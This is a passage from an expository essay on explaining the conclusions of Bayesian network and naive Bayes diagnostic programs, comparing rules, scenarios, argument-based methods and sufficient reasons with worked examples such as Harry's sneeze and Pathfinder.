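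### Merging rules or accepting the error

In his thesis, Shortliffe had already proposed solving this problem by grouping dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule. For A and D, a rule for patients with both findings would have a ratio of 12, and a rule for patients with only one would have a ratio of 2. These rules give the right answers and are easy to read. They treat the combination as one reason, so the credit doesn't have to be divided between the findings. But the doctor may not have tested for both findings, and the program needs separate rules for those cases. Two findings that can each be present, absent or untested need eight rules, and ten findings need 59,048.

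In *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis* (1983), Charniak argued that a program seldom needs separate numbers for a symptom's effect given each possible group of symptoms already observed. If it did, no method would work, because nobody would have those numbers. Often, one can remove the dependence between symptoms by naming an intermediate state. For example, a patient with hardened arteries who has one lung symptom is much more likely to have a second, because hardened arteries can lead to left heart syndrome, in which blood backs up into the lungs. Once the program takes the syndrome into account, it can treat the lung symptoms as independent of one another.

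This also improves the explanation, because the program can mention the syndrome that connects the symptoms. But there isn't always a natural intermediate state to add. According to Charniak's medical adviser, none explains why a second heart murmur is more likely after a first, and doctors just have to learn which murmurs go together. Charniak would handle such cases with a MYCIN rule that has several conditions, though he admits that MYCIN handles these rules poorly when one of the conditions is unknown.

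The Glasgow group instead adjusted all the weights together. For A and D, this gives the right answer in all four rows of the table if every patient has both tests. The calculation starts with odds of 1/27, the correct odds for a patient with neither finding, and multiplies them by 6 for each finding present. But a patient with A who has not been tested for D gets 18%, the figure for patients with A but not D, when the right answer is 40%.

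Another option is to keep the simple weights and accept some error. How much the error matters depends on the decision. For a patient with A and D, the disease is more likely than not whether we use the wrong answer of 80% or the right one of 57%. With the copied test result, the right answer was 40%, so the error makes the disease seem more likely than not when it isn't. A doctor who sees only the list of reasons can't tell these cases apart, because both lists contain two entries of 6.

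### What the network keeps fixed

A Bayesian network for Holmes's alarm needs arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, a prior of 10% for each cause, and a table with the probability of the alarm for each combination of causes. In our version, that probability is 0 if there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake and 1 otherwise. The 52.6% probability of a burglary given the alarm, its fall to 10% once we learn of an earthquake, and the independence of the two causes before we know about the alarm all follow from this network.

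Heckerman and Horvitz argue that a network is modular in a weaker sense. Suppose Holmes realises it is 1 April and his neighbour may be playing a trick on him. Adding a variable for April Fools' Day, with an arrow to the phone call, requires a probability for the new variable and a revised table for the call. The tables for the alarm, the burglary and the earthquake stay the same. In the version with a rule for every combination of observations, the same change doubles the number of rules.

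An engineer can therefore still check a network piece by piece. He can test how often a burglary sets off the alarm without knowing anything about the radio report. But he can't attach a fixed number to the alarm as evidence of a burglary, because the network doesn't contain one. It recalculates the alarm's effect each time from everything Holmes knows.

### Pathfinder's four methods

The builders of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, tried several of these approaches on the same problem. The project began in 1983 and covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 findings, most of which a pathologist sees under a microscope. Heckerman and colleagues recount that the first version used logical rules without numbers and could not represent uncertainty. It also annoyed their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, with questions that did not help to distinguish the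 diseases still under consideration.

They replaced the rules with a method based on the Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability theory that combines degrees of support. Nathwani was satisfied with the results. Then, without telling him, they switched to naive Bayes, using numbers he had already given them. After a few cases he exclaimed that the program had improved. This surprised them, because they had avoided naive Bayes for its false assumption that findings are independent. They later showed that the rival methods made assumptions at least as strong but left them implicit.

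In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, which also went online long after he wrote it, Heckerman (2013) formally tested the methods on 24 difficult cases. All three used the same probabilities, and Nathwani rated from 0 to 10 how well each method's results matched his own beliefs. The second method in the table multiplies likelihood ratios for each disease separately, much as MYCIN in effect did.

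| Method | Average rating | Cases (of 24) with the best diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8.52 | 17 |
| Separate likelihood ratios | 7.33 | 17 |
| Simplified Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 |

The first two methods differed in their probabilities but did equally well at choosing a diagnosis. The best diagnosis depended on Nathwani's probabilities and on how harmful he thought each mistake would be, so the test measured agreement with the expert who had supplied the program's knowledge. Heckerman had also dropped two cases in which Nathwani found the list of findings confusing and both better methods gave every disease a probability of zero.

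The builders had already merged the findings that overlapped most obviously. For example, they combined the size and the distribution of dead tissue into one finding with four possible values. Subtler overlaps remained, and Heckerman thinks they explain why Nathwani preferred the separate ratios to naive Bayes in five cases. Both methods counted overlapping evidence twice, which made their diagnoses too confident, but the method with separate ratios also tends to blur the differences between diseases, which partly cancelled the error.

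The last version was a Bayesian network that included the important dependencies. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) explains that he and Nathwani failed to draw it as a whole, but succeeded by comparing two similar diseases at a time, using only the findings that help distinguish them, and then joining the small graphs. This took about 40 hours. A second technique cut the number of probabilities Nathwani had to estimate, from 75,000 to 14,000. Heckerman judged that the gain in accuracy was well worth the extra work. But a doctor who wanted to inspect the grounds for one diagnosis would face a graph and thousands of numbers instead of a list of weights.

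### Rules and a network for liver disease

Different teams independently built the two liver programs, Hepar-RB with rules and Hepar-BN as a network, so the two approaches can be compared. Onísko and colleagues report that building Hepar-RB took about 150 hours of meetings with a specialist over four years. Designing the structure of Hepar-BN took about 50 hours with experts, and its probabilities came from patient records.

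They tested both programs on primary biliary cirrhosis, the only disease that both covered and enough patients had. Each program used the 46 findings common to both to decide whether a patient had the disease. The network counted as undecided unless one answer had a probability above 50%. It learned its probabilities from patients in either Warsaw or Rotterdam. When they tested it on patients from the same city, they left the patient being diagnosed out of the data. The totals below combine the results for patients with and without the disease.

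| Patients | Program | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 699 in Warsaw | Rules | 259 | 26 | 414 |
| 699 in Warsaw | Network with Warsaw data | 453 | 74 | 172 |
| 699 in Warsaw | Network with Rotterdam data | 246 | 21 | 432 |
| 181 in Rotterdam | Rules | 154 | 3 | 24 |
| 181 in Rotterdam | Network with Rotterdam data | 77 | 4 | 100 |
| 181 in Rotterdam | Network with Warsaw data | 85 | 58 | 38 |

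In Warsaw, the network with local data found 94% of the patients with the disease, while the rules found 62%. It also wrongly diagnosed the disease in 61 people, compared with 15 for the rules. But the rules came from the Netherlands, and when the network relied on Dutch data too, its advantage disappeared. On the Rotterdam patients, the rules did much better than either version of the network. The source of the knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it took the form of rules or a network.

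The test can't show how much harm fixed strengths did, because the programs differed in other ways. Hepar-RB's rules often have several conditions, which accounts for some of the dependence, and its designers deliberately let it leave a case undecided when information was missing. It left 59% of the 699 Warsaw patients undecided. Onísko and colleagues give the figure as around 35%, but that fits only the patients who had the disease.

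The developers found one clear advantage in the rules while building and testing the programs. They could follow Hepar-RB's trace to see how it had reached a diagnosis, and they had more direct control over its conclusions. With Hepar-BN, they learned what a change to the model had done mainly by running test cases.

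## Explaining the conclusion of a Bayesian network

Hepar-BN's developers relied on test cases because the calculations in a Bayesian network don't resemble a line of reasoning. The most direct way to find the probability of a disease is to take every combination of values for the unobserved variables, multiply the matching table entries for each one and add up the products. Faster methods reorganise this arithmetic without making it easier to read. A printout of the arithmetic would be as faithful as MYCIN's trace, but no doctor reasons this way. Holmes's alarm showed that a program can't print a list of findings with fixed strengths either. Anyone who wants to explain the conclusion has to describe something else, perhaps a step along one arrow, a path from a finding to the disease, or a complete account of what may have happened.

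### Harry's sneeze

*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013), a 1990 paper that went online much later, starts from how people handle uncertain evidence. Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud while solving problems like this one. Harry starts to sneeze while visiting a new acquaintance. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off his allergy. Then he notices small paw prints on the furniture, and later he hears a small dog barking next door. How likely is it at each point that he is getting a cold?

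Most people answered easily and almost never used numbers. When Harry sneezes, a cold is about as likely as not. The paw prints make a cold less likely, because they suggest a cat, which could also explain the sneeze. The barking makes a cold more likely again, because a dog could have left the prints.

Henrion and Druzdzel also give the probabilities for a small network. Before Harry sneezes, the chance of a cold is 8%, and the chances of a cat and of a dog are 10% each. A cat sets off the allergy 80% of the time, and nothing else does. A cold and an allergy each cause sneezing 90% of the time. A cat and a dog each leave paw prints half of the time, and there is a 10% chance of prints from some other source. A dog, if there is one, barks half of the time. The exact calculation gives:

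| What Harry has observed | Dog | Cat | Allergy | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Sneezing | 10% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| Sneezing and paw prints | 18% | 82% | 80% | 27% |
| Sneezing, paw prints and barking | 100% | 62% | 60% | 45% |

The last column matches what people said. Like Holmes's alarm, the barking has no fixed weight. Here it raises the probability of a cold from 27% to 45%, but if the program had no information about the furniture, the probability would be 52% with or without the barking.

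In the recordings, Henrion and Druzdzel found two strategies. Some people followed the effect of a finding from one event to the next. More often, people put together one or more complete stories and compared them. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, so it is hard to know how reliable "more often" is. Henrion and Druzdzel turned each strategy into a method of explanation, and their prototype program, QIQ, generates explanations of the second kind.

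### Following the arrows

The first strategy needs only the direction of each change. An arrow gets a plus sign if the cause makes the effect more likely and a minus sign if the cause makes it less likely. In Harry's network, all the signs are plus. The program multiplies the signs along a chain of arrows, which it can follow in either direction. More reason to believe there is a cat therefore means more reason to believe there is an allergy, and vice versa.

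Two causes of the same effect need separate treatment, because the dog and the cat have nothing to do with each other until Harry sees the paw prints. Henrion and Druzdzel prove a condition for what happens then. If A and B are independent causes of C, and someone observes C, compare

P(C | both A and B) × P(C | neither) with P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

If the first product is smaller, evidence for one cause counts against the other. For the paw prints, the products are 0.775 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, so the dog explains away the cat. If the first product is larger, each cause is evidence for the other. For example, flammable material and a spark can start a fire together, so a person who sees smoke and learns of the flammable material has more reason to believe there was a spark.

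Henrion and Druzdzel use this method to explain in four steps why barking makes a cold more likely:

1. The barking is evidence of a dog.
2. The dog helps to explain the paw prints, which weakens the evidence for a cat.
3. With a cat less likely, an allergy is less likely too.
4. The allergy now does less to explain the sneezing, so a cold becomes more likely.

The last two rows of the table confirm every step: the probability of the dog rises to 100%, the cat falls from 82% to 62%, the allergy falls from 80% to 60%, and the cold rises. A person can check each step without thinking about the rest of the network, just as they could check a single rule. Unlike a rule, though, the second step holds only because Harry has seen the paw prints, and the explanation includes that condition.

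The explanation leaves out the size of the changes. The same four sentences would be true if the barking had raised the probability of a cold from 27% to 28%. If the barking affected that probability by two routes, one raising it and the other lowering it, the signs alone wouldn't determine whether it rose or fell overall, because that would depend on which effect was larger. Henrion and Druzdzel avoided this problem by allowing only one route between any two variables.

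Describing probabilities in words can restore some of the information. QIQ, for example, calls the 8% chance of a cold "very unlikely". But people understand such phrases differently. Nuclear safety engineers mean something quite different by "uncommon" than physicians do. QIQ therefore lets users choose among several scales and can print the number beside the phrase.

### Comparing whole scenarios

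For the second strategy, QIQ lists complete scenarios that fit the evidence. Only four ways of combining the cold, the cat and the allergy could have made Harry sneeze:

| Scenario | Sneezing | With paw prints | With barking too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat | 46.7% | 18.1% | 38.3% |
| Cold, and a cat that sets off the allergy | 4.6% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Cold, and a cat but no allergy | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
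| No cold, and a cat that sets off the allergy | 47.7% | 73.3% | 55.2% |

After the sneeze, QIQ prints the first and last scenarios and groups the other two as "other less probable scenario(s)". It then explains that the first and last are about equally likely because the first requires a cold and the last requires a cat, which are about equally unlikely. A reader can see from this why the answer is near 50%, which the signs could not show. But to find out what effect the barking had, the reader has to compare two lists.

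The method is exact when it includes all the scenarios. But each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible scenarios, so in a larger network the program must leave most of them out. QIQ keeps the few with the largest shares and prints the total for each side, so the reader knows how much is missing.

Without those totals, the most probable scenario can be misleading. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) gives the example of a Mr Smith who has returned alive from a holiday. In the model, he was probably healthy, healthy people usually go hiking, and ill people usually stay at home. If the model treats hiking as one option, the most probable scenario is that he was healthy and went hiking. If it lists 100 trails separately, each trail gets a hundredth of that probability, and the most probable scenario is that he was ill and stayed at home.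 That scenario has a probability of only 15%, while the probability that he was healthy is 84% in both versions.

### A step that seems wrong

Sometimes a single step is the puzzling part. Sember and Zukerman (2013), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, another paper that went online long after its presentation in 1989, try to explain what happens at one variable when new information arrives. The belief in each possible value of the variable comes from two numbers:

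belief = causal support × evidential support, rescaled so that the beliefs add up to 1

Causal support comes from the variable's causes and evidential support from its effects. In their example the variable has three possible values, which we can think of as three diseases, X, Y and Z. New information about the causes changes the second column to the third:

| Disease | Causal support before | Causal support after | Evidential support | Belief before | Belief after |
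|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 45.2% | 42.9% |
| Y | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Z | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The causal support for X has increased, but X has become less probable. Their method first works out what a reader is likely to expect. If the expectation is correct, a sentence such as "the belief in X has increased due to an increase in its causal support" is enough. Here the reader would wrongly expect X to become more probable, so the explanation also has to cover its competitors, Y and Z. The evidence almost rules out Z, which leaves X competing with Y, and the support for Y rose by 21% while the support for X rose by only 10%.

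In a second version, the evidence against Z is weaker and the belief in X stays at exactly 16%. The explanation starts with a hypothetical case in which the evidence rules out Z, and belief in X falls relative to Y. The next step restores Z as a possibility. Because Z has lost causal support, belief in X rises relative to Z, which offsets its fall relative to Y.

The network never excluded Z, so this explanation helps readers understand the result but doesn't describe how the program reached it. Sember and Zukerman call their explanations "concocted" because they include only some of the competition between hypotheses. They say the explanations appear to satisfy users with varied knowledge of probability, but they report no experiment. Unlike the story of bacteria eating glucose, which is only a memory aid, the imagined case can be checked. Removing Z and recalculating lowers the probability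 of X from 19.2% to 17.8%.

### Which findings mattered

A doctor with twenty findings may care less about the steps than about which findings most affected the conclusion. Jaap Suermondt's 1992 program INSITE removed one finding at a time, recalculated the probability of the disease, and treated the finding as important if the probability changed a lot. Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn (1997) describe this method and their own variation on it in *BANTER*. Their program, a tutor for medical diagnosis, removes all the findings and then enters each one alone.

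The two methods can give very different answers. For Harry, the probability of a cold is 8% with no findings and 45% with all three:

| Finding | Cold, with this finding alone | Cold, with only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 52% | 8% |
| Paw prints | 8% | 52% |
| Barking | 8% | 27% |

Entering each finding alone would make the sneezing look like the only evidence. Removing each in turn shows that all three matter, and that the paw prints count against a cold. But Haddawy and colleagues give a case in which removal does worse. Suppose a disease has a prior of 10%, either of two findings raises it to 80%, and both together raise it to 81%. Removing either finding lowers the probability by only one percentage point, so INSITE would list neither as important, even though they are the only reason to suspect the disease.

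The obvious remedy is to test every group of findings. Suermondt considered it, but the number of groups grows too fast.

Both programs also look for the paths by which a finding affects the disease. INSITE drops a path if some variable along it hardly changes. BANTER rates a path by its weakest link, on the grounds that information has to pass through every variable on the path, and it shows at most five paths for each finding. In one case, BANTER explains why a 41-year-old woman with acute abdominal pain has a 22.7% chance of gallstones instead of the usual 12.8%. It reports that guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) alone would raise the probability to 17.5%, and her age alone would raise it to 17.2%. The path for guarding runs through an inflamed gallbladder, which gallstones can cause.

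This reads much like the clinic's ledger, and here the resemblance is fair, because multiplying the prior odds by the effects of the two findings gives 23.1%, close to the correct figure. But BANTER's list doesn't show whether this multiplication comes close. It would look just as orderly in Harry's case, where two of the three findings would be missing.

### Three levels of detail

*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) adapts Suermondt's method for trauma doctors, who have little time. Its network predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, within ten minutes of the patient's arrival at hospital.

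The first level of the explanation lists the important findings for and against the prediction. INSITE required the user to specify how small a change in probability to ignore. Kyrimi and colleagues' program starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it until at least half of the findings count as important. For one patient, it gives the probability of coagulopathy as 11%, which it describes as a 14% increase on the average patient. A hurried reader could easily misunderstand the 14%, which is an increase of about 1.4 percentage points. The findings in favour include blood in the chest and a severely reduced level of consciousness. Those against include a systolic blood pressure of 168.

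The second level names the unobserved variables through which the findings act, such as how well blood is reaching the tissues. To save time, the program considers only the target's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. The third level shows how each important finding affects these variables.

In Harry's case, with the thresholds from Kyrimi and colleagues' worked example, sneezing and barking both count as important evidence for a cold. The paw prints don't, because leaving them out changes the probability only from 45% to 52%. At the second level, the program would mention the allergy but not the cat or the dog, which are too far from the cold in the graph. The explanation would therefore be that sneezing and barking support a cold, and that an allergy has a probability of 60%. Both statements are correct, but they leave out the cat and the dog, so a reader could only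 conclude that barking is a symptom of colds.

A network with three findings is a harsh test for a method meant to shorten long lists. Kyrimi and colleagues also acknowledge both weaknesses, noting that removing one finding at a time can miss interactions and suggesting another level for variables further away.

They tested the program with 16 clinicians and ten real cases. Each clinician first assessed every case unaided, then saw the network's prediction for all ten, with the explanation for five of them. For 71% of the unaided assessments, the explanation contained at least half of the findings the clinician had considered important. This is a lenient measure, because extra findings in the explanation did not lower the score.

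The explanation did not significantly increase the clinicians' trust in the prediction (p = 0.82) or change how they would have treated the patients. For patients who did have coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation rated the risk higher than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). This was the only significant difference between the two groups among several comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear, but many found the third level too wordy. One asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level and only "partially supporting" at the third.

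The researchers had kept only cases that the network classified correctly. Higher trust would have been welcome in those cases, but a doctor needs an explanation most when the prediction is wrong. The study could not show whether this explanation would have helped a doctor notice the error.

### Explaining the fact instead of the belief

All these methods explain why the program believes something. Yuan and colleagues instead study what Lacave and Díez call explaining the evidence, which means finding the causes that best account for the observations. They want the explanation to include every cause that matters and no others.

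Their example is an electric circuit with four gates, A to D, that should block the current. A defective gate lets it through. Current can cross the circuit through A alone, or through B and then either C or D. The chances of a defect are 1.6% for A, 10% for B, 15% for C and 10% for D. Someone observes a current. To compare explanations, Yuan and colleagues use a generalised Bayes factor:

GBF = P(evidence | explanation) / P(evidence | any alternative to it)

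This is the likelihood ratio from the clinic, except that the explanation can include several variables. The program can leave any of them out, and it chooses the combination with the highest factor. The figures below follow from the paper's probabilities.

| Explanation | Its probability, given the current | Probability of a current if it is true | GBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C defective | 39.4% | 96.8% | 42.6 |
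| B and C defective, A and D sound | 34.7% | 96.5% | 39.6 |
| A defective | 39.1% | 90.1% | 39.5 |
| B and D defective | 26.6% | 98.2% | 35.9 |
| All four defective | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 27.1 |
| B defective | 64.9% | 24.0% | 16.7 |

Choosing an explanation by the second column would select B alone, even though current can't get through B without C or D. Choosing by the third would favour blaming every component. Choosing by the Bayes factor avoids both mistakes and also leaves out the statement that A and D are sound, which is probably true but doesn't help to explain the current.

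However, a defect in A has almost the same factor and probability as defects in B and C. An engineer who received only the top-ranked explanation would often test the wrong gates first. Yuan and colleagues therefore extended the method to produce several distinct explanations.

An explanation can have a high factor and still be improbable. For the clinic patient with finding A, the method would choose the disease, which has a factor of 6, although the patient is more likely to be well. A doctor could reasonably ask for either the most probable explanation or the most relevant one, but can learn what to expect only from the first.

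### Arguments that belong together

Other methods turn the network into arguments, like those a lawyer might make. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) describes a version by Timmer and colleagues. The program first draws a graph of the chains of reasoning that lead from the evidence to the conclusion, then constructs arguments from the graph and displays them as a tree. When several premises support one step, the tree doesn't show how much each contributes.

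Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, tried to fix this with what he calls factor arguments. A factor argument consists of one or more paths from the findings to the conclusion. At each step, the program uses the network's probability table to calculate how the premises change the odds of the next variable. His main example is a small network for lung disease, in which a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. The X-ray is evidence of tuberculosis or cancer, and since the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, it becomes evidence of cancer. The two findings form one argument because neither is enough to reach that conclusion alone.

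To decide whether to combine arguments, the program multiplies their separate effects and compares the product with the effect of the combined argument. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it presents the arguments as one. Otherwise, it presents them separately.

Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, illustrate this with a variable C that is true only if A and B both are. A and B are each independently true half of the time, so C starts with odds of 1/3. Learning that A is true multiplies the odds by 3, and so does learning that B is true. Treated as separate arguments, the two facts would multiply the odds by 9 and give C a probability of 75%, but C is certain when both are true. An explanation that lists A and B as two reasons, each with its own strength, therefore leaves out the additional effect they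 have together.

I think this is the best available replacement for the single rule. MYCIN's builders had to guess in advance which conditions to combine. Here the program needs to combine only the findings that interact in the case at hand, so the doctor gets a longer argument only where a short one would be inaccurate.

The calculation behind it is only an approximation, though, and Sevilla and colleagues call their measure of a step's effect "purely heuristic". They tested it on seven networks with up to 37 variables, choosing the findings and the question at random 200 times for each. Multiplying the effects of the arguments gave probabilities that were wrong by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, though they ranked the cases in nearly the right order. For ALARM, the largest network, Sevilla's earlier paper reports an average error of 8.6 points, against 22.4 points if one ignored the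 evidence. In log-odds, however, the median error was about the same with the arguments (1.63) as without them (1.62), so in half of the cases the odds were wrong by a factor of five or more.

Harry's sneeze shows how such errors arise. In the network, sneezing is 12.6 times as likely with a cold as without one, so the sneeze raises the probability of a cold from 8% to 52%. By the published definition, the factor argument has an effect of only 2.1, which would raise it to 15%. That effect is calculated from the sneezing table alone, as if the allergy were equally likely to be present or absent, but in this network the allergy has a probability of 8%.

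The program then puts the effects into words, describing a conclusion as "moderately" more likely if its log-odds change by 0.5 to 1 and "strongly" more likely if they change by 1 to 10. Harry would therefore read that sneezing makes a cold moderately more likely, although the true change counts as strong. Even when the numbers are correct, "strongly" can mean multiplying the odds by anything from 2.7 to 22,000. A and B in the clinic both count as strong evidence on this scale, though A is twice as strong as B.

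The search is also slow. Sevilla and colleagues combine at most two paths at first to save time, and recommend the method for networks of around 20 variables.

### What readers preferred

Butz and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation by showing them to 20 people from various professions. Eight had never heard of Bayesian networks, and only three claimed basic knowledge of them. All the explanations concerned the same network, about a murder case. They were Timmer's tree, a comparison of scenarios, an earlier version of Kyrimi's three levels, and a text generated by a method that Butz and two colleagues had developed.

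Scenarios did best, with 12 people reaching a conclusion from them without doubts. Thirteen could not reach any conclusion from the three levels. Eleven people voted the three levels the most confusing presentation, and eight voted for the generated text. Some complained that the text's language was unnatural. But when Butz and colleagues asked which presentation gave the most insight, 11 people chose the plain diagram of the network and four chose the scenarios.

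The success of scenarios fits Henrion and Druzdzel's recordings, in which people often made up stories unprompted. However, the comparison was not quite fair, because the murder network had been an example for the scenario method. Butz and colleagues also recorded whether people felt they had reached a conclusion, not whether they had understood the explanation.

Sevilla and colleagues tested factor arguments on the lung network, which has eight variables. They recruited 25 people from their professional contacts in computer science and engineering and excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each person saw two cases with three explanations: a bare statement of how the probability had changed, Kyrimi's method, and factor arguments. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 and then chose the one that helped them most.

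| Measure | Bare statement | Kyrimi's method | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped them understand how and why the probability changed | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Chosen as most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Participants clearly preferred factor arguments, and the preference would be hard to attribute to chance alone. The evidence is a little weaker than the statistical test suggests, because most people voted twice and the test treats every vote as independent. Some participants thought the factor arguments contained too much detail, while others found the detail useful. None took part as a clinician, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would agree. Kyrimi's clinicians found most of the three-level explanations clear, perhaps because they already knew how the findings were connected.

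All these programs produce their sentences from templates, which explains some of the complaints about unnatural language. A language model could make the sentences read better, but it might also add a plausible cause that played no part in the calculation, or change "weakly" to "strongly". Such errors would be harder to spot in smoother text, and someone would still have to check every statement against the network's numbers.

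None of the three studies asked readers to predict what the network would conclude if a finding were different. This would test understanding more directly than a rating does, and it is easy to score because the network can calculate the right answer. For Harry, researchers could ask how barking would change the probability of a cold if nobody had looked at the furniture. Readers of the four-step explanation could work out that it would not change, since the second step depends on the paw prints. Readers of the shorter list, which gives sneezing and barking as the evidence for a cold, would probably get it wrong.

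## Turning weights into exact rules

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient or send him home needs a yes or a no, and a probability provides that answer only after somebody has set a threshold. Weights are easier to replace with rules that only have to reproduce the decision, because such rules don't need the fixed strengths that caused errors when findings overlapped. If a program works from a limited number of yes-or-no findings, these rules always exist, because one can write a rule for every combination of findings, but people may not be able to read them.

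### The clinic with a threshold

The clinic's three findings can combine in eight ways. The probabilities below come from the same ledger as before, and the last two columns show which patients the program would treat at thresholds of 40% and 30%.

| A | B | C | Probability of disease | Treat at 40%? | Treat at 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | absent | 77.8% | yes | yes |
| present | present | present | 50.0% | yes | yes |
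| present | absent | absent | 36.8% | no | yes |
| absent | present | absent | 20.6% | no | no |
| present | absent | present | 14.3% | no | no |
| absent | present | present | 6.9% | no | no |
| absent | absent | absent | 4.1% | no | no |
| absent | absent | present | 1.2% | no | no |

At 40%, the program treats a patient exactly when A and B are both present, so C doesn't affect the decision. At 30%, it treats when A is present and either B is present or C is absent. Each rule gives the same decisions as the sum in all eight cases, so a clinic that only wanted the decisions could use the rules without the weights.

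It would lose some information by doing so. C is still evidence, even though the first rule doesn't mention it. For a patient with A and B, the absence of C raises the probability from 50% to 78%, but both figures are above the 40% threshold. A doctor who saw only the rule could easily conclude that C has nothing to do with the disease. He also couldn't tell that one untreated patient missed the threshold by 3 points and another by 39.

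The rule is also harder to maintain than the ledger. Suppose the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 12%. In the ledger, only the prior changes, from −2.20 to −1.99. The patient in the third row now has a 41.7% chance of being ill, so the rule for a 40% threshold becomes the one that used to apply at 30%, and C matters again even though its weight is the same. The rule merges the prior, the threshold and the weights, so a doctor who disagrees with one of them can't correct it separately.

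### Sufficient reasons

For the patient with all three findings, A and B settle the decision at 40%, because the decision would be to treat him with or without C. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call a set of findings like this a prime implicant explanation. The set guarantees the decision whatever the patient's other findings are, and removing any finding from the set would lose that guarantee. Later papers call it a sufficient reason.

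A case can have several sufficient reasons. At 30%, a patient with A and B but not C has two sufficient reasons to treat: the presence of A and B, and the presence of A with the absence of C. For any patient without A, that absence alone is a sufficient reason not to treat.

Shih and colleagues' own example is a naive Bayes program that admits students to a university if their probability of being suitable is at least 50%. It considers whether they have work experience, are applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and have good enough grades. All four count in an applicant's favour, and someone who has all four has three sufficient reasons:

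- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

These three sufficient reasons are also the complete rules for admission, covering the six of the 16 possible applicants whom the program accepts. A ledger for the same applicant would list four points in her favour. The first sufficient reason shows that she would have got in even if she had failed the exam and applied before, which the ledger doesn't show.

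Sufficient reasons can also show when to stop testing. With a threshold of 30%, a doctor who finds that A is absent can skip the other two tests, because neither could change the decision. But sufficient reasons don't determine what to do when testing stops too early. A patient with A and no other test results has a probability of exactly 40%. The decision at the 30% threshold still depends on B, so there is no sufficient reason for either decision, and someone has to choose whether to test for B or treat him now.

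### One reason is easy to find

For naive Bayes, a program can find a shortest sufficient reason very quickly. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, do it by sorting. Take the patient with A and B but not C, and a threshold of 30%. His total in the ledger is 1.25 and the threshold is −0.85, which leaves a margin of 2.10. The program works out how far the total would fall if each finding were reversed:

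| Finding | Fall in the total if reversed |
|---|---|
| A present | 2.60 |
| B present | 1.79 |
| C absent | 1.25 |

It then keeps findings from the top of the table until reversing the rest can't wipe out the margin. If it keeps only A, reversing B and C could lower the total by 3.04, which is more than the margin. If it also keeps B, reversing C could lower the total by only 1.25, so A and B are a sufficient reason.

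The method works because the ledger is a sum. Reversing B lowers the total by 1.79 whatever happens to A and C, so the program doesn't have to test combinations. One can't draw up such a table for a Bayesian network in which findings interact.

Listing every reason can produce more than anyone would want to read. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes programs on 37 public datasets and listed the sufficient reasons for 94,174 cases. They found an average of about 29,200 per case, even though they stopped counting at a million, a limit some cases reached. The program that listed the reasons never needed more than 12 seconds to list a million.

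Suppose a disease has ten findings of equal weight, and a program counts a patient's findings and treats anyone with at least five. Writing this single instruction as if-then rules takes 252 rules, one for each possible group of five findings. No rule is redundant, because a patient could have exactly the five findings it lists. If the program requires ten findings out of twenty, the number of rules rises to 184,756.

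A patient with all ten findings has 252 sufficient reasons, so a program that prints only one needs a rule for selecting it. Marques-Silva and colleagues' method picks a shortest reason, but here all 252 are the same length. A lender in the same position could always print whichever true reason was least likely to cause trouble.

### Merging branches

The 252 rules contain a lot of repetition, which a flowchart can avoid. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012), a 2003 conference paper that went online later, showed how to convert any naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that takes the findings in a fixed order and ends in a yes or a no. Unlike the branches of a tree, those of a decision diagram can rejoin.

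At the clinic with a threshold of 20%, for example, the program treats patients in the first four rows of the table. The probability before the test for C is 25% if A is present and B is absent, and 12.9% if A is absent and B is present. But in both cases the program will treat the patient if and only if C is absent. The rest of the flowchart is therefore the same, and the program can merge the two branches.

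With ten findings of equal weight, a diagram only has to record how many have been present and absent so far. It needs 30 decision points instead of the 252 rules, and for ten findings out of twenty, it needs 110 decision points instead of the 184,756 rules.

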